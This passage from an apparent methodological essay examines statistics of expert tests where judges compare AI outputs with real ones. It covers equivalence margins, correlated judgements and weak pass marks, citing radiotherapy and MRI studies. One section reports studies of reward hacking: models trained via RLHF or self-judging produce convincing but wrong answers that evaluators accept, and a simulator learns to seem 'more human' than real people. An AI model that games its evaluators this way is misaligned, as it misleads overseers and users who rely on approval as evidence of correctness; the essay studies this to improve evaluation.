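The problem can be worse when researchers rely on the p-value without looking at the accuracy. In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues asked five specialists to label single medical images as real or generated. Each model's test had 20 images, half of them real. For one model that generated liver scans, the specialists mistook 24 per cent of the generated images for real and 30 per cent of the real images for generated. They were therefore right in 73 of their 100 judgements, far above chance. The paper nevertheless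 lists this result (p = 0.748) among those suggesting that the specialists saw real and generated images as equivalent.

Woodland and colleagues describe a sensible test, which compares how often specialists say "real" for generated images and for real ones. Here those rates would be 24 and 70 per cent, and with five specialists such a large gap could not give a p-value as high as 0.748. The published p-value seems to come from comparing the two error rates, 24 and 30 per cent, which would be similar for any judge who makes both kinds of mistake equally often, however skilled. The specialists' realism ratings for the same model did differ clearly between real and generated images (p = 0.001).

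### Testing for equivalence

In an equivalence test, the tester must show that the true rate is close to 50 per cent, rather than assume it is until the data show otherwise. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference from 50 per cent that would be too small to matter. Adding it to and subtracting it from 50 per cent gives the upper and lower limits. The tester then usually runs two one-sided tests (TOST), each at the 5 per cent level. One tests the hypothesis that the true rate is at or above the upper limit, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is at or below the lower limit. If the tester can reject both, they can claim equivalence within the margin. This amounts to checking whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between the limits.

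With a margin of 10 points, the limits are 40 and 60 per cent. In the qualitative coding study, the model won 250 of 515 decisive choices, which would pass because the 90 per cent interval runs from 44.9 to 52.2 per cent. With a margin of five points, the same result would narrowly fail because the lower limit would be 45 per cent.

If the true rate is exactly 50 per cent, the number of independent judgements needed for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence is approximately

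*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / margin²

with the margin as a proportion. The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent significance level, and the 1.282 from allowing a 10 per cent chance of failure at each limit. The table also shows how many judgements an ordinary two-sided test needs to detect a real preference with the same power:

| Aim | True rate | Independent judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Show equivalence within 30 points | 50% | 24 |
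| Show equivalence within 10 points | 50% | 214 |
| Show equivalence within 5 points | 50% | 857 |
| Detect a preference | 70% | 47 |
| Detect a preference | 60% | 194 |
| Detect a preference | 55% | 783 |

These figures are optimistic. If the true rate is 52 per cent instead of 50, showing equivalence within five points takes about 1,700 judgements, because 52 is closer to the upper limit of 55. Opt-outs also increase the number of pairs needed. If 36 per cent of answers are "either", as in the lymph-node study, a test needs about 335 pairs to get 214 decisive responses.

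A tester who only wants to show that a model is not much worse than the reference can drop the upper limit and run a non-inferiority test, which needs about 155 judgements with a 10-point margin. This test suits most preference questions, since few people would object if experts preferred the model. Identification questions usually need both limits, because judges who are wrong much more than half the time can also tell the items apart.

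For complicated designs, simulation is more reliable than a formula. The tester assumes plausible win rates, simulates thousands of datasets and counts how often the planned analysis gives the right answer. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) reports such a simulation for a test that ranked several systems. The analysis recovered the right ranking 87 per cent of the time with 60 participants and 92 per cent with 80. The team aimed for about 100 participants and ended up with 106, who made 3,180 valid judgements.

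The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the data, based on how the result will be used, because no formula can supply it. The human baseline is one reasonable source. If a second doctor's outlines win 45 per cent of comparisons with the first doctor's, a five-point margin requires the model to do about as well as another doctor.

### The synthetic MRI study

*Deep-learning-based generation of synthetic 6-minute MRI from 2-minute MRI* (Wahid, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the conclusion depends on the margin. The model turns a two-minute scan of the head and neck into an image that resembles a clearer six-minute one. Three radiation oncologists each saw 100 pairs of slices from five patients, with a real six-minute image beside the synthetic version, and said which was real and which they preferred.

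| Physician | Correct identification | 90% confidence interval | Preferred the real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 43–59% | 66% |
| 2 | 56% | 48–64% | 46% |
| 3 | 59% | 51–67% | 61% |

The intervals here are calculated from the published percentages as if the 100 judgements were independent. Wahid and colleagues ran an equivalence test for each physician and concluded that all three identification rates and all three preference rates were equivalent to chance. Their margin was 30 points, so they counted any true rate between 20 and 80 per cent as equivalent to guessing. They give no reason for this margin, although they based the margins for another part of the study on how much doctors' own outlines vary.

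A margin of 30 points is far too wide to support the claim. A physician who is right 80 per cent of the time has a d′ of 1.19, about the same as the judges in Zhao and colleagues' study had when recognising GPT-4's answers. Wahid and colleagues' test would have classed a physician with 68 correct answers out of 100 as "equivalent to chance", although someone guessing would do that well less than once in 1,000 attempts. The preference of the first physician in their study for the real image passed the equivalence test (p = 0.02) even though it differed significantly from an even split (p = 0.002, exact binomial test).

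With a margin of 10 points, only the first physician's identification rate would have passed. The second physician's would have needed a margin of more than 14 points and the third's more than 17. The physicians evidently found the task hard, but the data don't rule out a modest ability to spot the synthetic images.

These scores also come from the second of two rounds. In the first, the physicians distinguished the real and synthetic images more clearly, partly because the synthetic ones were blurry. The team sharpened them and repeated the test two weeks later, so the published result applies only to sharpened images. All three physicians preferred the real images for slices that contained a primary tumour, a difference that may matter clinically but that the overall preference rates don't show.

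### Judgements that are not independent

All the sample sizes above assume independent judgements. In the cervical cancer study, nine oncologists judged the same 200 slices, so their 1,800 judgements were not independent. If the program makes an obvious mistake on one slice, most of the nine will reject its outline. On six slices, all nine chose the program's outline. If each oncologist had chosen independently at their own overall rate, this would have happened on less than one slice on average.

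The within-item correlation, ρ (rho), describes how much more alike two judgements of the same item are than two judgements of different items. If *m* judges each see every item,

effective number of judgements = total / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. With an assumed ρ of 0.3, it is 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4, so the 1,800 judgements are worth about 529 independent ones. The result depends heavily on ρ:

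| Within-item correlation | Worth of 1,800 judgements (200 items, nine judges) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 |
| 0.12 | about 920 |
| 0.3 | about 529 |
| 1 | 200 |

Few papers publish enough data to estimate ρ, but Shen and colleagues do. Their two oncologists both chose the program's outline on 35 slices, both chose the manual outline on 28, and disagreed on the other 49. This gives a ρ of about 0.12, so 0.3 may be too high for close comparisons between outlines. It could easily be too low for a task where some of the model's errors are obvious.

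Ignoring the correlation makes a result look more certain than it is. In the cervical cancer study, the program won 975 of the 1,800 choices, or 54.2 per cent. The p-value would be about 0.0004 if the choices were independent, but it is about 0.055 with an effective sample size of 529.

The formula also shows that each extra judge adds less information than the last. With a ρ of 0.3, 100 judges looking at the same 200 slices would produce 20,000 judgements, equivalent to only about 650 independent ones. Three judges looking at the same 600 slices would produce 1,800 judgements, equivalent to 1,125 independent ones. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore usually add cases before adding judges, provided there are enough judges to represent the profession.

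Items can be related too. Both the cervical cancer study and the MRI study took 20 slices from each patient, and a model that handles one patient's anatomy badly will probably do badly on several of those slices. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of chatbots that yield to false medical claims, uses the design effect to allow for this. Its human raters labelled 480 items, and the study treats the 48 items for each of its ten medical questions as a group. With groups that large, even a small correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size. If ρ were only 0.05, the 480 items would be worth about 143 independent ones.

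Judges also differ from one another. The standard deviation of the nine oncologists' individual rates was 6.8 points, whereas chance alone would have produced about 3.5 points if they all had the same preference. Some evidently liked the program's style more than others did, so another panel of nine might give a different result.

Liu and colleagues' published p-value of 0.139 takes this into account. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the nine oncologists' totals reproduces it exactly, so the analysis had nine observations instead of 1,800. A 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the nine rates is about 49 to 59 per cent. This approach allows for differences between judges but treats the 200 slices as the only ones of interest.

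A mixed model handles both sources of variation. In its simplest form, the probability *P* that a judge chooses the model's output is

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = μ + item effect + judge effect

where μ (mu) is the overall preference. The item effect is positive for cases on which the model did well, and the judge effect is positive for judges who tend to like its work. The analysis estimates how much these effects vary and widens the confidence interval for μ accordingly. The tester can add terms for position or type of case to the same equation.

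Resampling, also known as bootstrapping, does much the same job with fewer assumptions:

1. Draw 200 items at random from the 200 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw nine judges from the nine in the same way.
3. Calculate the win rate for the drawn judges on the drawn items.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

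If the items come in groups, such as slices from the same patient, the tester draws whole patients in the first step. Neither method works well with very few judges, because three people are too few to show how much members of a profession differ. In that case it is better to report each judge's results separately, as Wahid and colleagues did, and limit the claim to those judges.

Accounting for judges' habits can make a study considerably more expensive. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared an analysis that tracks each rater across items with one that ignores who gave which rating. Tracking raters produced higher p-values. For DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, it also raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on one measure of error.

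### The 30 per cent pass mark

Several radiotherapy papers use a fixed pass mark instead of these calculations. In *A blind randomized validated convolutional neural network for auto‐segmentation*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2021) showed ten clinicians 100 slices from patients with rectal cancer. Each slice had a manual outline and a program's outline in random colours, and the clinicians chose the better one. The program would pass if clinicians preferred its outline on more than 30 per cent of slices. They chose it 40.5 per cent of the time in the first round and 45.2 per cent two weeks later, and Wu and colleagues reported that the program had passed.

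On an ordinary analysis, the panel preferred the manual outlines in both rounds. Treating the ten clinicians' rates of choosing the program's outline as the observations gives 95 per cent intervals of 35 to 46 per cent in the first round and 43 to 48 per cent in the second, both below 50 per cent. One clinician chose the manual outline on 70 slices and the program's on 30. The paper counts this as meeting the criterion, although the criterion requires more than 30.

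The program may still be good enough to use. When the same clinicians scored single outlines from ten other patients, they rated 94.6 per cent of the program's outlines and 94.0 per cent of the manual ones as needing at most minor revision. These ratings support Wu and colleagues' claim of clinical usefulness much better than the pass mark does.

Wu and colleagues give no source for the 30 per cent, but their paper shares several authors with the slightly earlier one by Liu and colleagues, who took the same figure from Turing. Geng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards deep-learning (DL) based fully automated target delineation for rectal cancer*, call the figure "an empirical value" and cite Liu and colleagues, who did not derive it from data. Geng and colleagues' program won about 52 per cent of comparisons, so the low threshold made no difference to their result.

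The 30 per cent figure comes from Turing's 1950 paper. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions, and so at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. His own criterion for the game, that interrogators should be wrong as often as with two human players, was stricter than this forecast.

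Using the forecast as a pass mark is questionable even on an identification question, because a judge who is right 70 per cent of the time in a two-item test has a d′ of 0.74 and can clearly detect a difference. Bürkle, Kuhn and colleagues (2024), in *A student trained convolutional neural network competing with a commercial AI software*, at least applied it to mistakes about origin. Four observers said whether single outlines came from an expert or a program, and the program would pass if they were wrong more than 30 per cent of the time. For outlines of the rectum, they were wrong 49.2 per cent of the time in one group of patients and 39.1 per cent in another. The first figure is close to guessing and the second suggests that the observers may have noticed a difference, but both count as a pass.

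On a preference question, a model can pass the 30 per cent threshold even if experts prefer the reference in 699 of 1,000 comparisons. The 30 per cent is then the model's win rate rather than the judges' error rate, because judges aren't trying to identify anything. A tester could instead require the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's win rate to be above 45 per cent, or above the win rate of a second expert against the same reference.

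## How a plausible wrong answer can beat the truth

A model can clear any of these thresholds with wrong answers. When a case has one true answer, such as the bacterium that caused a patient's infection, a model's answer that differs from it in substance is wrong. Judges who prefer the model's answer in such a pair have chosen an error over the truth, so a rising win rate on these pairs means only that judges are choosing errors more often.

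This argument fails if the case has several right answers, as with the synthesis routes and the meningitis prescriptions, or if the reference is faulty, as some of the self-rated empathy scores probably were. Many outputs combine parts that have several right answers with parts that have only one. A radiologist can word a report in many acceptable ways, but the left lung either contains a nodule or doesn't. The tester has to separate differences in substance from differences in wording before counting a win as an error.

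### Three possible diagnoses

Suppose the evidence in a case leaves three possible diagnoses. Among patients with this evidence, 50 per cent have A, 30 per cent B and 20 per cent C. The model and the judge have no information beyond these odds. The judge sees the true diagnosis beside the model's and has to say which is which.

A model could sample from the odds, answering A half the time, B 30 per cent of the time and C 20 per cent. It is right when its draw matches the truth, which has a probability of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The probability that the truth is A and the model answers B is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the probability of the reverse is also 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The same symmetry holds for the other pairs, so even the best expert can only guess which answer is the model's.

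Another model always answers A. It is right 50 per cent of the time, and no model with the same evidence can do better. But a judge who knows this can identify the model's answer whenever the true diagnosis is not A, which is in half of the pairs. In the other half, both diagnoses are A, so the judge guesses and is correct half the time. The judge is therefore right in 50 + 25 = 75 per cent of pairs.

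| | Samples from the odds | Always answers A |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 38% | 50% |
| Detection by a judge who knows the model's habits | 50% | 75% |
| Wins when the diagnoses differ and the question is "Which is more likely?" | 50% | 100% |

The last row shows the results for a question about likelihood. The judge picks A in every pair where the diagnoses differ, so the always-A model wins all of these pairs with a wrong diagnosis. The judge's reasoning is sound, since A is more probable on the evidence, and only someone with the test result could know that this patient is an exception. A judge who doesn't know the model's habit would probably answer the identification question the same way, and would then be right in only 25 per cent of pairs.

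A detection rate of 50 per cent is compatible with any level of accuracy. If a model had access to the test result and always gave the true diagnosis, the two items would be identical and the judge would have to guess. A model could also use the test result to give a wrong diagnosis every time. Suppose it answers A when the truth is B or C, and when the truth is A, it answers B 60 per cent of the time and C 40 per cent. Its answers still have the frequencies 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and in any pair the judge sees, each diagnosis is equally likely to be the true one. The judge would again be right half the time.

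### The perception-distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that accuracy and realism conflict in a similar way when software restores damaged images. An original image *X* becomes a blurred or noisy image *Y*, from which the software produces an estimate *X̂*. Blau and Michaeli define two quantities:

- distortion, E[Δ(*X*, *X̂*)], the average difference between each restored image and its original
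- perceptual quality, *d*(*p*<sub>*X*</sub>, *p*<sub>*X̂*</sub>), the distance between the distribution of real images and the distribution of restored ones, where a lower value is better

The second quantity doesn't involve comparing an image with its original, so software that ignored *Y* and returned a random real photograph would score perfectly on it.

If *d* is the total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, it has a direct link to Turing-style tests. A judge who sees one image at a time, with real and restored images equally common, can be right at most this often:

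best possible detection rate = ½ + ½ *d*<sub>TV</sub>

For the always-A model, *d*<sub>TV</sub> is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5, which gives 75 per cent, the same as with pairs.

The perception-distortion function is the best realism that any method can achieve without exceeding an average distortion *D*:

*P*(*D*) = min *d*(*p*<sub>*X*</sub>, *p*<sub>*X̂*</sub>), subject to E[Δ(*X*, *X̂*)] ≤ *D*

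The theorem states that *P*(*D*) never increases as *D* increases, whatever measure of distortion the tester uses. Allowing more error doesn't rule out any method, so the best available realism can't get worse. *P*(*D*) is also convex if *d* is convex in its second argument, as total variation is. This is because if a coin toss decides which of two methods to use on each image, the average error is halfway between theirs, and the distance from real images is at most halfway between their distances.

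Convexity means that each further gain in accuracy reduces realism more than the last. In the three-diagnosis example, a model could answer A 70 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C never. It would be right 44 per cent of the time, and a judge seeing single answers could detect it 60 per cent of the time. Compared with a model that samples from the odds, it is six points more accurate and its detection rate is 10 points higher. Always answering A would add another six points of accuracy but raise the detection rate by a further 15 points.

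Blau and Michaeli illustrate the conflict with noisy pictures of handwritten digits and blanks, with blanks making up about one in eleven. Minimising the squared error produced blurry digits, because the best estimate is an average of all the digits that might be there. Choosing the most likely picture avoided blur but returned more and more blanks as the noise increased, because the blanks are all identical while each digit's probability is split among many variants. A diagnostic model could fail similarly by answering "no disease" whenever that is more likely than any particular disease.

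A method can achieve perfect perceptual quality with at most twice the lowest possible mean squared error by drawing its answer at random from the possibilities that fit *Y*, weighted by their probabilities. A similar limit applies when answers are either right or wrong. If the most likely answer has probability *m*, a model that samples is right at least *m*² of the time. Its error rate is therefore at most 1 − *m*² = (1 − *m*)(1 + *m*), which is less than twice the error rate of always giving the most likely answer. In the example, the error rate is 62 per cent for sampling and 50 per cent for always giving the most likely answer.

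The result assumes that the software can't recover the original exactly from *Y* and that an ideal judge knows both distributions perfectly. It also assumes that the judge sees only the restored image, while an expert usually sees the case file too. To fool an ideal expert who has the file, a model has to match the distribution of possible originals for each case, not only the overall distribution. This exactly doubles the lowest possible mean squared error. For example, suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and the model receives a measurement with normal noise of the same variance. The lowest possible mean squared error is 0.5. Matching the overall distribution raises it to about 0.59, and matching the distribution for every measurement raises it to 1.0.

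The theorem describes a limit, and many models are far from it. Those models can become more accurate and more realistic at the same time, and better input, such as a sharper scan, moves the limit. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge images fourfold. None had both the lowest distortion and the best perceptual quality, and among the programs closest to the limit, the more realistic ones were less accurate. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes the extension to compression, where the number of stored bits is a further constraint.

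### What makes an error persuasive

The judge in the three-diagnosis example made the best possible use of the evidence. Real judges are also swayed by qualities that have little to do with truth. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers tended to reward dense text and long lists of references, even when the references were not credible or relevant. *DR-Arena* (2026) describes a similar case, in which crowds ranked one of two research assistants higher and an automated examiner preferred the other. The logs suggest that the crowds gave more weight to fluency and presentation, while the examiner penalised invented details.

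People can also be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Correct answers got an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and incorrect ones got 3.62. When participants learned which answers were wrong, their trust in those answers fell by 1.42 points, so they cared about accuracy but had trouble assessing it. They were not specialists judging their own field, and experts would presumably do better on the medical questions.

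People can prefer a model's answer even when they find it less human-like than a real one. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real ones from an online platform. They judged a model's direct answers less human-like in 93.3 per cent of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4 per cent. The annotators made both judgements on the same screen, so one may have influenced the other.

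*The detectability paradox* (Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues, 2026) tested experts on medical reports. A language model extracted structured patient records from real English and French reports, and Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model, wrote new reports from the records. Nine physicians and trainees gave the reports an average of 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy, fluency and completeness. Asked whether a person or a machine had written a report, they were right 60 per cent of the time, slightly but significantly better than chance. A trained classifier was right 98 per cent of the time. By Blau and Michaeli's formula, this implies a total-variation distance of at least 0.96, so the two kinds of report differed greatly in ways that the experts missed.

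Rouhizadeh and colleagues warn that invented details could spread unchecked if doctors can't recognise machine-written reports, but the experiment doesn't test this. A doctor who can't tell who wrote a report may still notice that it lists the wrong drug, and the classifier detects machine text without checking whether it is true. The quality scores are more relevant because the experts had the patient records to check against, but an average score doesn't distinguish a trivial slip from a dangerous omission. Rouhizadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and call for future studies to classify errors by the harm they could cause.

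### Training a model to win approval

Persuasive errors may become more common if developers train a model to win approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to produce outputs that score highly on a measure of human approval, usually one predicted by a second model, the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this made wrong outputs harder to catch. Their 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program. The evaluators approved more outputs after training, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The evaluators also accepted more of the wrong ones:

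| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' comments help explain why. One agreed with a wrong answer because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed.

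Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The code also cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable for the model in training. With the full text, a newer model and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

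They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their result still makes it doubtful that ordinary RLHF has effects as large as those Wen and colleagues measured. But it doesn't change the fact that the human evaluators, with three minutes each, accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, even though they had the passage in front of them and a financial incentive to be right.

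Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern with models as judges. A small language model had to answer school maths problems without showing any working, which kept its accuracy low. It then judged its own answers without seeing the solutions and learned from those judgements. Training raised the share of answers that the model judged correct from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were actually correct stayed at about 20 per cent. Other judges also accepted wrong answers. Even when three models from different developers all had to agree, they accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers.

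The size of the problem depends on how often the model is wrong. If *a* is its accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *r* the share of right answers that the judge rejects, then

approval rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *r*

Approval can exceed accuracy, *a*, by at most 1 − *a*. When accuracy is 20 per cent, the gap can be as large as 80 points, and in Zhou's main experiment it was about 74. Training did not inflate approval on a test of factual questions that the model already answered correctly 89 per cent of the time. A tester should therefore worry most about persuasive errors on hard cases, where experts often have the most trouble checking an answer.

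### Realistic images that don't match

Some researchers try to reconstruct what a person is looking at from a recording of brain activity. A clear, realistic picture used to seem like strong evidence that the method worked. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) traces this to the beliefs that realistic images are hard to produce and that a faithful reconstruction would look realistic. Image generators have undermined the first belief, because they can turn a rough category such as "aeroplane" into a photorealistic aeroplane that differs from the one the person saw. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of work on reconstructing imagined pictures, notes that researchers have even got convincing images from randomised brain data by generating many and keeping the best.

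Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the problem as a likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(convincing if faithful) / P(convincing if not faithful)

Seeing a convincing output multiplies the odds that it is faithful by Λ (lambda). Suppose 90 per cent of faithful outputs look convincing but only 2 per cent of unfaithful ones do. Λ is 90/2, or 45, so a convincing output is strong evidence of faithfulness. If a researcher makes 20 independent attempts and shows only the best, the chance that at least one unfaithful output looks convincing is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33 per cent, and Λ falls to about 2.7. If the generator's outputs look convincing 90 per cent of the time whether or not they are faithful, Λ is 1 and a convincing output is no evidence of faithfulness.

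In an expert test, the tester needs to know how often judges accept wrong outputs, as well as how often they accept right ones. Showing judges only the model's best output for each case also weakens the evidence, unless people will also pick the best output when they use the model.

Realism can be a poor guide to usefulness even when there is no particular original to match. In *The Beauty or the Beast*, Xing, Nan and colleagues (2023) generated images of tissue samples to help train a classifier that was right 84.2 per cent of the time without them. A clinician and a technician, answering jointly, recognised only one of 12 images from StyleGAN2, an image generator, as generated, and three of 12 from a latent diffusion model. Adding StyleGAN2's images to the training data improved the classifier's accuracy by 0.08 percentage points, while adding the diffusion model's images improved it by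 3.64 points.

StyleGAN2 had produced many images with nearly the same layout. Each one could look real, but the classifier learned little from them as a set, and a judge who sees only a few images can easily miss the repetition. The human test was very small. Realism still mattered, since the images that were easiest to identify as fake, from a third generator, made the classifier worse.

### When learning to pass makes a model more accurate

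There is also good evidence on the other side. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to pass for a much stronger one, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The small model answered questions, and DeepSeek estimated the probability that each answer was its own. The higher this probability, the greater the small model's reward. It never saw a correct solution or an answer written by DeepSeek, yet it became more accurate on new questions in all four subjects:

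| Test | Accuracy before | Gain, in percentage points | Mixed questions on which right answers earned more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 57.9% | 12.4 | 71.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 55.7% | 13.0 | 83.0% |
| KodCode (programming) | 38.8% | 5.4 | 78.1% |
| Spider (database queries) | 47.9% | 11.9 | 89.5% |

The last column, from one of the three training runs, explains much of the gain. When the small model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, DeepSeek usually judged the right ones more like its own. DeepSeek was 26 to 41 points more accurate than the small model to begin with, so correctness was one sign that an answer was DeepSeek's. Among failed programs, DeepSeek also tended to favour those closer to working.

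To check that DeepSeek was responding to correctness and not to style, the researchers took 100 right answers from each subject and made each one wrong with a small change, such as replacing the final number. Separately, they added a harmless line at the start. In all four subjects, the error lowered the reward by more than the harmless line changed it. This is persuasive but not conclusive, because the working in the maths and reasoning answers still pointed to the original result, so DeepSeek may have reacted to the contradiction.

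With GPT-5 Mini as the judge, the small model's accuracy rose by 6.9 to 15.6 points in three subjects but fell by 22.7 points in maths, even though the judge kept approving its answers. GPT-5 Mini had claimed 85 per cent of the small model's maths answers as its own from the start, so the small model had little left to learn from the reward. The small model also drifted into a number format that the scoring program rejected, so the fall may reflect formatting more than mathematical ability.

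This result contrasts sharply with Zhou's, though both experiments used GSM8K. The judge's strength can't fully explain the difference, because larger judges also accepted most of the wrong answers in Zhou's experiment. Visible reasoning probably matters a great deal, because it gives a judge something to check. The model that imitated DeepSeek showed its reasoning, and when Zhou let models do the same, their accuracy was much higher and their approval rate exceeded their accuracy by only about 9 to 13 points.

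*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reward for a task without a single right answer. Its model predicts what a particular person will write next in a chat or on Reddit. A model judge compared the real message with the simulated one and rated which was more likely to be the real person's, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 7 most strongly favoured the simulated one. Human judges then chose the simulated message 57 per cent of the time for chats and 50 per cent for Reddit. The simulated messages were about as close in content to the real ones as those from a model trained specifically to match them.

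These wins are not errors in the way a wrong diagnosis is, because the person could have written many other things. Wang and colleagues still stopped increasing the reward above a rating of 5, because in early experiments the model learned to write messages that the judge found "more human" than the real ones. A real person sometimes changes the subject abruptly, and a judge looking for the most likely message will tend to reject such a message, just as the judge in the three-diagnosis example rejected B and C.

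### Building accuracy checks into the test

Training on indistinguishability worked when the judge's verdicts tracked correctness, so a tester should find out whether the experts' verdicts do. To check facts, the experts first need the source documents and enough time to read them, which a limit of 30 seconds or three minutes may not allow. It may also help if they write down their own answer before seeing the two items, as the meningitis specialists did in the MYCIN study. Zhou found that a model judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers, but accepted only 1.2 per cent when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was shown. The effect will probably be smaller with people, but the precaution takes little effort.

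Accuracy also needs its own score, as Blau and Michaeli recommend for images. When the correct answer is known, the tester can check each output against it and report the judges' choices separately for right and wrong outputs. Suppose a model gives the true diagnosis in 120 of 200 cases. Both versions in those pairs are correct, so the judges can choose only by wording, and they choose the model's version 60 times. In the other 80, they choose the model's wrong diagnosis 48 times. The overall win rate of 54 per cent (108 out of 200) looks like a modest success, even though the model was wrong in 40 per cent of cases and the judges preferred its wrong diagnosis to the true one in 60 per cent of those. For longer outputs, someone who did not take part in the judging can list the factual errors and grade each by the harm it could do. A "neither" option helps only partly, because judges won't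 use it for an error they find convincing.

Testers can measure how well the judges detect mistakes by planting a few errors. They take some correct items, change one important fact in each and show the altered version beside the original. If the judges choose the original in 30 of 40 pairs, they missed a quarter of the errors, though with so few pairs the true figure could be from about 13 to 41 per cent. The rest of the item has to match the changed fact, because a conclusion that contradicts the findings is easier to spot than a consistent mistake. The errors should also resemble the model's own in type and severity. As another control, testers can show the judges an output that the model produced for a different but similar case. If the judges often accept it, they are responding to general plausibility, as the psychiatrists apparently did when PARRY gave random replies.

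Judges can give a short reason for each choice, naming the statement or feature that decided it. People can't always explain their choices accurately, but their reasons give the tester something specific to check. If a judge prefers a report because "it cites more studies," the tester can check whether those studies exist, and if a judge writes that "the other report misses the fracture," the tester can look for the fracture on the scan.

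## What it means when experts cannot tell the difference

Judges can score 50 per cent on an identification question for two reasons. The model's outputs may not differ from the references, so the text contains no information about its source, or they may differ in ways that the judges miss. Zhao and colleagues call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. A failure of encoding would be a strong result for the model, while a failure of readout would mainly be evidence about the judges.

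An equivalence test can show that a panel is close to guessing, but not why. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) points out that a crude way of scoring a text can lose information about its source but can't create any. The sources may therefore differ by any amount even when a judge performs at chance, whereas one judge or program that reliably beats chance proves that they differ. No experiment can prove that there is no difference. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) defines a strict form of indistinguishability, in which two systems respond alike in every possible context, and notes that there is no good way to test it because the contexts are endless.

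Some judges can easily identify machine-written texts that others cannot tell from human ones. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, gave nine people 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. The four who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, flagged 56.7 per cent of the machine's articles and 51.7 per cent of the human ones as machine-written. This is close to guessing, though they felt confident. The other five, who often used such models for writing, flagged 92.7 and 4.0 per cent respectively. If the researchers had recruited only the first four, they might have concluded that the articles were indistinguishable.

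Results near chance are common. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies in which people tried to tell AI content from human content. In 17 of them, whose judges included surgeons, clinicians and university lecturers, the researchers doubted that people could beat chance. At least one of these results arose because judges failed to use differences they could detect. Women who chatted with an unseen partner identified it correctly 85 per cent of the time if the researchers had warned them that it might be a chatbot, but only 52 per cent without the warning.

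Ramos's comparison with chance also understates how well people do, because it uses the number of judges as the sample size. In one of the studies, two raters spotted AI-written personal statements with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy, but with a sample size of two, even that result is not significantly better than guessing.

### People, models and a simple classifier on the same answers

Zhao and colleagues used their short-story experiments to measure encoding and readout separately. Each of the 3,824 people judged a single pair of answers, one human and one from GPT-4 or GPT-5, and every pair appeared in both orders. The two models also acted as judges, each on pairs that contained its own generation's answers. The table shows each judge's d′:

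| Judge and text | Asked to find the AI's answer | Asked to find the human's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4's answers | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4, GPT-4's answers | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People, GPT-5's answers | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5's answers | 2.09 | 2.01 |

Zhao and colleagues don't divide by √2, as the two-item formula given earlier does, so the people judging GPT-5's answers were right about 65 and 55 per cent of the time, not the 71 and 58 per cent that formula would give. GPT-5 was right at least 85 per cent of the time on the same pairs, so the answers contained far more information about their source than people used.

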